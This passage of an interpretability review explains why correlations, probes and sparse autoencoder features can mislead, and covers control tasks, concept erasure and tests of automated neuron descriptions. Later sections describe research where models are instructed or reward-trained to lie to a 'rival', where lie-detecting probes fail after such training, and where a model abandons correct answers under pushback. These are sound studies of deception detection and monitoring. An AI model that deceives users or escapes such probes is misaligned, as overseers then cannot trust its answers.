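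The confounder may also lie inside the model. Joshi and colleagues consider a layer whose activations accurately predict whether a language model will refuse a request. The layer may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both these activations and the refusal. The predictive accuracy fits both explanations equally well.

Such correlations can mislead even in a system that people fully understand, such as a microprocessor. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* treats each switch of a transistor from off to on like the firing of a neuron. While the processor ran video games, a small number of transistors switched at rates closely tied to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. The processor's design shows that none of the five examples in the study is directly related to the brightness of the pixel being drawn, though a neuroscientist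 who saw the same pattern in a brain cell might conclude that the cell handles brightness. The correlation probably arises because the stage of the game affects both the brightness and the transistors' activity.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) reports similar cases in language models, where patterns that earlier researchers had taken for hidden reasoning also appear in control models without the supposed mechanism and do not consistently affect behaviour.

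### What observation alone can settle

Observation is enough to expose h₂, provided that the researcher also records h₁. Among the 500 sentences where h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 in 25 and 1 in the other 475, and y is 1 in all of them. Among the 500 where h₁ is 0, y is always 0, whatever the value of h₂. Once h₁ is held constant, h₂ makes no difference. The standard formula for removing the influence of a confounder is

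p(y = 1 | do(h₂ = v)) = Σ p(y = 1 | h₂ = v, h₁ = a) × p(h₁ = a),

where the sum runs over the two values a of h₁. It gives 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for both values of v, which is exactly what an intervention would have shown.

This works only if holding h₁ constant removes every source of correlation between h₂ and y except any effect of h₂ on y, and if h₂ still varies while h₁ is constant. Here that variation comes from the 5 per cent of sentences in which the inputs disagree. The chance that a sample of twenty sentences contains none of these is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, and in such a sample h₂ would be indistinguishable from h₁.

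For h₁ and h₃ the second condition fails however large the sample is, because they never disagree. Three units that are each 0 or 1 have eight possible combinations, but normal running produces only the four in the table. A rule for y fits every recording if it is right on those four, whatever it gives on the other four, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit perfectly. They include y = h₁, y = h₃, the larger of h₁ and h₃, the smaller of h₁ and h₃, and a majority vote of all three units. Under the majority rule, h₂ would decide the verb whenever h₁ and h₃ disagreed, so the recordings establish only that h₂ has no effect when h₁ and h₃ agree. Recording more sentences would not rule out any of the 16 rules, but four interventions, one for each missing combination, would rule out all but one.

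This is an example of a general limit on observational data, one that *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) describes as standard. Learning from the data with a more powerful neural network does not remove the limit. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) consider all the causal models that fit the data and find the two that disagree about the largest share of possible interventions. In the worst case, any method that learns only from observation will be wrong, on average, about at least half that share. The rules y = h₁ and y = h₃ disagree about every experiment that flips exactly one of the two units, so no method that uses only recordings can guarantee better predictions about those experiments than a coin toss.

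Khanzadeh and colleagues also demonstrate the problem in trained image classifiers. They trained networks on 60,000 images of three handwritten digits, in which the colour of the ink went with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels in 26 per cent of cases, and colour-based labels differed from shape-based labels equally often. The held-out images could not have revealed this, because colour and size went together in them too.

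Holding the entire input constant removes confounding, but it also removes the variation a researcher needs to learn from. The input and the weights fix every activation in a network, so two normal runs on "The keys to the cabinet" have the same h₁, h₂ and h₃. An observational study of a network therefore always has to compare different inputs, and it relies on the assumption that the differences it does not control for do not affect the output. An intervention does not need this assumption, because it changes an activation while keeping the input the same.

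### What a correlation does establish

Correlations can support causal claims about what affects a component if the researcher controls the inputs. Suppose the researcher uses "The key to the cabinet", "The key to the cabinets", "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinets" equally often, so that the number of the subject varies independently of the number of the nearest noun. The researcher would find that h₁ and h₃ still follow the subject, so the number of the subject affects them. h₂ would no longer follow the subject, and would predict the verb correctly only half the time. In ordinary text, h₂ has a correlation of 0.90 with the number of the subject even though the subject's number does not affect it.

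Neuroscientists faced the same question earlier, because they can usually record a brain but can rarely control the activity of its parts. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out which causal conclusions such recordings support. An encoding model predicts brain activity from an experimental condition, such as what a person sees, and a signal is relevant in this analysis if it varies with the condition. A decoding model predicts the condition from brain activity, and a signal is relevant if leaving it out makes the prediction worse when all the other signals are available.

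What can be concluded also depends on whether the condition is a stimulus, which comes before the brain activity, or a response, which comes after it. Experimenters can assign stimuli at random. If a signal then varies with the stimulus, the stimulus must affect it. They cannot assign responses in this way, so a signal that varies with the response may cause it or may only share a cause with it. Weichwald and colleagues' rules for signals whose relevance is known in both kinds of analysis are as follows:

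| Varies with the condition | Improves decoding | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect of the stimulus | Possibly a cause of the response |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

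"Context" means information that helps a decoder interpret other signals. Suppose one signal is the sum of a reaction to the stimulus and an unrelated fluctuation, while another contains only the fluctuation. A decoder can subtract the second signal from the first to recover the reaction more accurately, so the second signal improves decoding although the stimulus has no effect on it. A decoder may also ignore a signal that the stimulus does affect if other signals already contain the same information. Decoding results alone therefore show that the stimulus affects at least one of the signals, but not which ones.

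Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to recordings of electrical brain activity from 17 men who saw on-screen instructions either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They analyzed six signals from different parts of the brain. All six varied with the instruction, so the instruction affected all of them. Only two, from regions that deal with movement and with vision, improved decoding. The rules imply that the instruction affected the other four only indirectly, and that it affected at least one of these two directly, meaning not through any of the other five signals. The encoding analysis alone could not separate direct from indirect effects.

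The rules allow far fewer conclusions about responses. Weichwald and colleagues discuss a review of research on emotional memory. The review took a correlation between amygdala and hippocampal activity as support for the view that the amygdala improves memory by modulating the hippocampus. If that view is right, amygdala activity should correlate with better memory but add no information about memory once hippocampal activity is known. Even if both predictions held, the hippocampus might instead be affecting both the amygdala and memory.

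A component's relation to a network's output is of this kind, since the output comes after the activation. If we treat y as the response, all three units in the small network vary with it, so each is a possible cause. But none improves decoding when the other two are available, because h₂ adds nothing to h₁ and h₃, and h₁ and h₃ add nothing to each other. The rules therefore imply that none of the units is a direct cause of y, which is true of h₂ but false of h₁ and h₃.

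The rules fail here because they assume that two quantities are statistically independent only when the causal structure makes them so. Causal theorists call this assumption faithfulness, which is unrelated to the faithfulness of an explanation to a network. Weichwald and colleagues defend it by arguing that exceptions require an exact coincidence and so should be rare in nature. That defence is weaker for neural networks because they are deterministic. If the input is among the recorded variables, it alone determines the output, so no activation can improve the prediction. The rules would then imply that no hidden unit in any such network directly causes the output.

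### Search cost and causal support

Researchers continue to use correlational methods largely because interventions take much more computation. Recording a network takes one run per input, however many components the researcher wants to examine. Testing by intervention takes a further run per input for each component. In Pythia-70m, the last column alone contains 3,072 numbers across the six layers. Recording them on 1,000 sentences takes 1,000 runs, while changing them one at a time takes about three million more. Testing every pair to find those that back each other up, as h₁ and h₃ do, would take 4.7 billion. Joshi and colleagues add that interventions also require human labour, since people often have to judge which concepts the changed outputs express.

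Activation space has infinitely many directions, so researchers can't test them one at a time, but an optimisation procedure can search them all at once. A probe, which is a classifier trained to read a property from activations, finds the direction that best predicts that property. The researcher has to choose the property and label examples of it, whereas a sparse autoencoder requires neither step. Other methods search for directions that have a predicted effect when replaced. These directions have better causal support, but Mueller and colleagues point out that the methods need labelled data or a clear hypothesis about how the model performs the task.

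Requiring a hypothesis is a limitation because models often do things in ways people do not expect. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a network that plays the board game Othello. Researchers first supposed that it represents which squares hold black and white pieces. Later work found that it represents them as "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", so the representation switches with every turn. Unsupervised correlational methods can search an infinite set of directions without anyone having to guess the representation in advance. Exhaustive intervention needs no hypothesis either, but it works only for a finite list of components.

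In Mueller's view, the drawback of correlational methods is that they have lower faithfulness and causal efficacy on average. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. Causal efficacy is how far changing what an explanation names changes behaviour as the explanation predicts. If h₂ determined the verb, flipping it would change the verb in every sentence, but it does so in none. Flipping h₁ changes the verb in the half of the sentences with a singular subject. Mueller does not measure the average difference between methods, but Mueller and colleagues cite several studies to support the view that probes can return many false positives, meaning components that correlate with a concept without mediating it.

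Many researchers therefore use correlations to choose candidates and interventions to test them. This method rules out components like h₂ with modest effort, but it misses any cause that isn't among the candidates, and some causes show no correlation at all. In the hierarchical equality task, for example, if each of the four objects is 1 or 0 at random, the value of any one object is uncorrelated with the right answer, even though changing it always reverses that answer.

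## Probes: information that can be read out and information the model uses

Probing is a long-established correlational method for finding candidate components. Barez and colleagues place its most productive years between 2016 and 2019, when researchers trained probes to detect syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length in the activations of language models. The probes detected a great deal of information, and researchers have argued ever since about what these results mean.

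### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer of a language model contains the grammatical number of the subject. The researcher runs the model on several thousand sentences, stores the vector h that the layer produces in one column, and labels each vector 1 for a plural subject or 0 for a singular one. The model's weights stay fixed while the probe learns to predict the labels. A linear probe computes

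p(plural | h) = s(w·h + b),

where w·h is a weighted sum of the activations, b is a constant, and s is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the probe answers "plural" when the activations lie far enough along it.

The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences. Accuracy is the usual measure, but it has to be compared with a baseline. If 80 per cent of subjects are singular, a probe that always predicts "singular" is right 80 per cent of the time. Many recent studies instead report AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen plural example a higher score than a randomly chosen singular one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

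A high score shows that a weighted sum of the activations separates plural from singular subjects on inputs like those in the test. This correlation does not show that the model uses the direction defined by those weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists this limit of probes among the field's unsolved problems. A low score does not show that the activations lack the property, because the model may store it in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

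### Control tasks

A powerful enough probe can score well mostly by learning the task itself. Activations usually identify the word they came from, so a probe with enough training data could label parts of speech accurately by memorising that "keys" is a noun and "are" is a verb, even if the model doesn't classify words as nouns or verbs.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for this and applied it to ELMo, a 2018 language model. Its control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 parts of speech used in the real task. The tag stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cabinet" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control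 task.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the largest one learned the meaningless tags nearly as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may have come from information about which word was present.

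Other researchers have criticised the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike anything in natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe for which selectivity was misleading. The probe scored about 94 per cent on parts of speech and 74 per cent on random tags, making it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels. In effect they can, because they identify the word and the word determines the label.

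One alternative to selectivity is description length, the amount of information needed to transmit both the probe and the labels it predicts. A probe that has to memorise thousands of words takes more information to transmit, so memorising increases the description length. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports that this measure does not require the careful tuning of the probe's size that selectivity does.

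Researchers now adapt control tasks to whatever shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters predict which activations from a chain of reasoning steps will succeed when patched. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

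### Properties that the task does not need

Even a perfectly selective probe may find information that the model does not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task where a chosen property could not help, then probed for that property. The networks had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or left it open. From a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, the researchers selected 102,452 in which both sentences had singular subjects. Because the subject's number never varies in these pairs, it cannot help a network classify them. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample from the whole collection.

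In one typical design, a probe read subject number with 78.8 per cent accuracy from the network that could not have used it and 79.5 per cent from the comparison network, against a chance level of 50 per cent. Much of the information came from the word vectors both networks started with, which were pretrained on other text. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, the two figures fell to 69.1 and 68.5 per cent, still above chance and about equal.

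An artificial task removed any influence from earlier training. Networks had to judge whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. Half of the strings also had the letter c inserted at a random place. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but probes detected it well above chance. They detected it less accurately in smaller networks, which performed just as well on the main task, so networks may retain irrelevant information simply because they have room for it.

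The experiments used small networks of an older kind, so they do not show how often large language models encode information they do not need. They do show that a probe's success is not enough to establish that a model uses the information. Ravichander and colleagues considered probe accuracy a good guide to what information is available to someone who wants to use the activations for another purpose.

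### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used a probe as the first step of an intervention. If a model uses a property, removing that property from its activations (known as concept erasure) should harm its performance. Elazar and colleagues applied a concept erasure method to BERT.

1. Train a linear probe for the property, such as part of speech, and note the directions it uses.
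2. Remove those directions from every activation vector. For a single direction u of length 1, the new vector is h′ = h − (u·h)u. Since u·h′ = 0 for every input, the old probe can no longer distinguish one input from another.
3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors. It often finds further directions with some of the same information, so remove those too, and repeat until a new probe does hardly better than guessing the commonest label.
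4. Let the model predict words from the altered vectors and measure how much accuracy it has lost.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original vectors, to see how much of the loss would have occurred anyway.

The last step matters because any large change to the activations is likely to do damage. In the main experiment, the researchers altered the output of BERT's final layer. Before the change, the model identified the word in each position from this output with 94 per cent accuracy.

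| Property | Commonest label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
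| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing part-of-speech information harmed BERT's performance far more than removing random directions. In a related experiment, it also made BERT replace "and", "of" and "a" with words like "rotate", "say" and "final", as one would expect if the model had lost information about what kind of word belonged there. Removing information about where a phrase starts did no harm, although a probe could find the start with 85 per cent accuracy.

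Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy does not track importance to the task. The rank correlation between the two was close to zero, about 0.09 in size. With only six properties, however, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so this is weaker evidence than the phrase-boundary result. The correlation also depends heavily on one property, grammatical role. Removing it meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, which leaves almost nothing, and random removal was nearly as harmful. If one counts only the loss beyond that from random removal, the figures in the table give a correlation of 0.58. The study therefore shows that a property can be easy to read but unimportant to the task. It leaves open whether readable properties tend to be more important.

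The importance of a property also depends on the task and the layer. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to name. With the word hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while random removal lowered it only to 57.3. The layer matters because the model may have finished using phrase boundaries by the final layer.

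This erasure procedure can remove too little, because it removes only what a linear probe can find. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers still recovered most of it. Erasure may also remove too much, taking away other properties that correlate with the target. To check for this, the researchers gave the model the correct labels as extra input and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech but reached only 73.8 per cent for grammatical role, so in that case the procedure had removed other information too.

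### Readable information in recent models

Researchers have since applied the same logic to questions about reasoning, honesty and error. Instead of writing out their reasoning, latent reasoning models compute a few vectors, called latent thoughts, and take them back in as input before answering. Earlier researchers had decoded the latent thoughts of two such models, Coconut and CODI. In Coconut, on puzzles that require following links in a graph, they had found what looked like a search through several possible paths. In CODI, they had found what looked like intermediate results of arithmetic.

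Aswal and colleagues trained versions of Coconut and CODI from GPT-2 Small, then removed the latent thoughts at test time. On the graph puzzles, Coconut's accuracy fell from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent and CODI's stayed at 80.0. On arithmetic, Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent and CODI's from 41.8 to 25.6. So both models relied on their latent thoughts for arithmetic, but Coconut did not need them for the graph puzzles, where researchers had seen a search.

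A model might be able to answer without its latent thoughts but still use them when they are present. Aswal and colleagues therefore also patched latent thoughts from a normal run into a run on a different prompt. On graph puzzles, this did not move the model toward the original answer. On arithmetic, it brought Coconut and CODI closer to the original answer than patching any other position did. The readable patterns were present on both tasks, so their presence did not predict whether patching would have an effect.

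In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The probe's direction was already known to affect behaviour, so they asked which parts of it were responsible. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features once by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and once by how strongly a tiny change in the feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

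Removing 16 features that were high on both lists reversed 13 per cent of the model's answers, and removing 54 reversed 27 per cent. Removing features that were high only on the probe's list reversed 6 per cent, and removing random features reversed 1 per cent. The model still gave a coherent answer, "True" or "False", every time. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half: 12.2 per cent for shared features, 8.5 for probe-only features and 1.0 for random ones. Even probe-only features affected behaviour much more than random ones, so a close match with the probe was informative, but it did not reliably pick out the features that mattered most.

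This is partly because a feature contributes to the probe's reading in proportion to both its match with the probe's direction and its own activation, so a closely matching feature that is rarely active contributes little. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features chosen by taking activation into account, 17.6 per cent of answers reversed, compared with 6.1 per cent when they removed the 16 closest matches.

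In medical question answering, the information a probe can read seems to affect the model's answers without offering a way to correct them. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Liu uses the term overthinking for wrong answers to questions that the model got right in at least 60 per cent of its attempts. A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.7 per cent for always choosing the more common label. Liu then tried to prevent the errors by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations, but accuracy hardly changed in 29 configurations tested on 1,273 questions. The probe's confidence on a question was also almost uncorrelated with the effect of steering (−0.002), so there was no sign that steering worked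 where the probe's signal was clearest. The same code could steer refusals in a separate test.

Yet erasing the information lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, whereas ten random erasures raised it by an average of only 0.3 points. About 88 per cent of the overthinking direction coincided with a general direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, and Liu argues that the signal is entangled with computation the model needs. The study also shows that classification accuracy does not identify a single direction for intervention. Probes and simple differences between average activations classified three types of error almost equally well (51.2 and 51.5 per cent), although their directions were quite different. The overthinking probe was only about five points better than the baseline, however, so these results may not apply to more accurate probes.

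### Probed information that does affect behaviour

The best-known case of an intervention confirming a probe concerns Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained to continue lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. In *Emergent World Representations*, they report that linear probes misclassified about a fifth of the squares, while probes with a hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent. They then adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output showed a different piece on a chosen square, and let the network continue. Its predicted moves changed to suit the edited board, with about 0.1 errors per board, compared with about 2.7 without the adjustment. This worked even for boards that no legal game can produce.

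The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify pieces as black or white rather than as the player's own or the opponent's. Once Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) corrected the labels, a linear probe read the board accurately, and adding the corresponding directions to the activations changed the network's moves as expected. This evidence is unusually strong because each edit implies a specific set of legal moves, which a general disturbance of the network would be very unlikely to produce. It also helps that the legal moves can't be determined without knowing the board.

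A more accurate probe may also be more likely to find a direction the model uses. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied capitulation, in which a model gives a correct answer, the user objects, and the model switches to a wrong one. They collected questions on which a model sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm, and took the average difference in activations between the two outcomes as the direction. They scored it like a probe, on held-out questions. Before collecting data, they set a minimum AUROC of 0.70 for a direction to count as usable, and only the three largest of their eight models reached it. They then removed the direction at every layer in three models.

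| Model | AUROC | Change in rate of giving in (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only removing the best-scoring direction had a clear effect, reducing the rate from 17.8 to 13.0 per cent. The direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B also predicted capitulation better than chance, but removing it had no clear effect, so statistical significance did not guarantee a causal effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts its causal relevance.

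Three models are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since they differ in much besides their AUROC. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B, though the interval for Llama-3.1-8B is not. The researchers postponed a fourth test, on Qwen2.5-14B (AUROC 0.720), to stay within their budget. They also compared Qwen2.5-7B only with the weak direction in a different model, which cannot show what removing another direction from Qwen2.5-7B would have done. Accurate probes can also find directions that have no effect, as with phrase boundaries in BERT. Even so, the result gives some reason to test the directions of the best probes first.

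### When an activation counts as a representation

Researchers often claim not only that a probe can read a property from a model's activations, but that the model represents the property. *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three conditions for that second claim. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. An accurate probe is evidence only for the first condition. For example, BERT's final layer carried information about where phrases start, but there was no sign that BERT used it when it could see the word it was predicting.

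Geiger and colleagues apply the conditions to the staged circuit for the hierarchical equality task, in which B₂ is 1 if the second pair of objects match and 0 otherwise. B₂ carries information about whether they match because the objects determine its value in normal running. The circuit uses this information because its answer, C, depends on B₂. If something disturbs the circuit, it can misrepresent the objects. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the second pair differ, so B₂ should be 0 and the answer should be no. If a researcher forces B₂ to 1, the circuit answers yes. Geiger and colleagues find it natural to say that the circuit misrepresents the second pair as the same, which helps to explain the mistake.

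The misrepresentation condition is meant to distinguish representing a property from merely varying with it. If an activation represents plurality, it should also be able to misrepresent plurality, and those errors should help explain why the model produces wrong verb forms. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts close equivalents of the information and use conditions but rejects this one. Harding holds that representation explains a model's successes and misrepresentation its failures. The paper argues that neither explains anything alone, so a test for representation does not need the third condition. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which may suit language research but not a general theory.

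This disagreement has little effect on how researchers should test a probe, since both sides require that the model use the information as well as contain it. The edits to Othello-GPT provide evidence of use and also produce something like misrepresentation. After an edit, the network's activations represent a different board from the one implied by its list of moves, and its output moves fit the edited board instead of the real one.

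### Probes that only have to predict

A probe used only for prediction doesn't have to read a direction that the model uses, provided that the correlation holds wherever people rely on the probe. Liu's probe could not help to correct medical answers, but a related probe on the same model could help to decide which ones to withhold. The related probe ranked correct answers above incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.610 on a separate test set, 0.041 higher than the best of five simpler measures of uncertainty.

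The correlation may not hold when the inputs or the model change. Liu's probe had an AUROC of 0.716 on held-out answers from the original data, but only 0.610 on the separate test set. The problem is harder for lie detectors, because people want them to work on models that have learned to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, but also cites a study in which the average AUROC fell to 0.376 on unfamiliar kinds of input after the models were trained further.

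Jayabahu tested whether a score below 0.5 shows that a model has learned to hide the truth. The test was a game in which the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite value to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival in every test. A probe that had learned to read the secret value from conversations with allies then scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which is almost perfectly wrong.

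This happened because the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same in conversations with an ally, so training on those conversations cannot determine which of the two the probe tracks. In conversations with a rival, they are always opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1. The same probe therefore scored 0.994 as a detector of the answer the model was supposed to give. A probe that Jayabahu trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true value with an AUROC of 1.000.

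The truth was still available in the activations, but the test was easy because the prompt stated the secret value outright and the second probe had about twice as many training examples. Jayabahu did not test whether the model used the information. That may not matter for a lie detector. A direction that drives the answer could even be the wrong one to read, since the answer is false whenever the model lies.

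A probe's accuracy on familiar inputs doesn't show whether it will fail in this way. In another experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, and trained a new probe on the ally conversations for each. The new probes' AUROCs on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained under one reference instruction scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all fourteen. Under one instruction, the new probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986, though both had correctly classified every ally conversation in the test.

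## Sparse autoencoder features and written descriptions of neurons

Sparse autoencoders, unlike probes, need no labels. Since 2023, researchers have used them to extract candidate features, sometimes millions at a time, from models as large as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Nobody can inspect that many features by hand, so another language model usually writes a short description of each, such as "legal terminology". Both steps rely on activations recorded while the network runs normally. Several groups have since used interventions to test whether the features and their descriptions reveal anything about what drives a model's behaviour.

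### Training a sparse autoencoder

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction and using only a few of the directions at once. An activation vector x would then be a sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where each f is a direction, each a is the amount of it present, nearly all the amounts are zero on any given input, and m is much larger than the number of entries in x.

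A sparse autoencoder tries to recover this sum from the vectors alone. It has two parts:

z = σ(Wₑx + bₑ), x̂ = W_d z + b_d.

The encoder turns x into a long list z of feature activations, with a curve σ that sets most of them to zero. The decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on a layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B whose vectors have 2,304 entries, using 500 million tokens of web text. The standard training procedure adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

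L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second term penalizes feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features. λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer designs drop the penalty and fix the number of active features instead.

This loss does not include the model's output. Suppose a property contributes an amount a along a direction of length 1 that it shares with no other property. If the autoencoder gives this direction the activation z, the property adds (a − z)² + λz to the loss. This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at z = 0 if a is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a property that contributes 2 gets an activation of 1.5, while one that contributes 0.4 gets none. The autoencoder would keep the larger contribution and drop the smaller one even if no later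 layer used the larger one and the smaller one determined whether the model wrote "are" or "is".

Braun and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with a loss that compares the model's outputs with and without the reconstruction. Researchers also commonly check a finished autoencoder by replacing x with its reconstruction x̂ and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. This check is an intervention, but it tests all the features together, so it does not show what any one of them does.

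An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations accurately without finding the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder with exactly 3,200 features each. When all directions were active equally often, three of the four designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of these three came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, the fourth design recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them the most common ones.

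Theory predicts this problem. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs that no method can recover the variables behind a dataset without labels or further assumptions about the data. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the available text, a method may find a direction for the combination but has no basis for separating the two.

### How features get their descriptions

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) produced the first very large set of automated descriptions, covering about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Researchers later applied much the same procedure to sparse autoencoder features.

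1. Run the model on a large body of text and collect the excerpts on which the neuron is most active.
2. Show these excerpts to a stronger language model and ask it to describe in a phrase what they have in common. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4.
3. Give the description, without the activations, to a language model and have it predict how active the neuron will be on each token of a set of excerpts.
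4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

Predicting an activation for every token takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues (2024) introduced two scores that need less. In detection, a language model uses the description to identify which excerpts contain an activating token. In fuzzing, it receives excerpts with certain tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether those tokens are the activating ones.

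All these scores measure association only.

### GPT-4's descriptions under test

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the OpenAI descriptions in two ways. They first checked whether each neuron was active on all the text that fits its description and on no other text. They sampled 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 (the top 0.6 per cent of the collection) whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. They also collected passages on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the words it was active on fit the description.

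Neurons were active only 64 per cent of the time in sentences that fit their descriptions, and only 50 per cent of the words that activated them fit. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. The average F1 score, which combines the two rates and is 1 for a perfect description, was 0.56. Descriptions assigned to neurons at random scored zero, so GPT-4's descriptions did contain information about the neurons.

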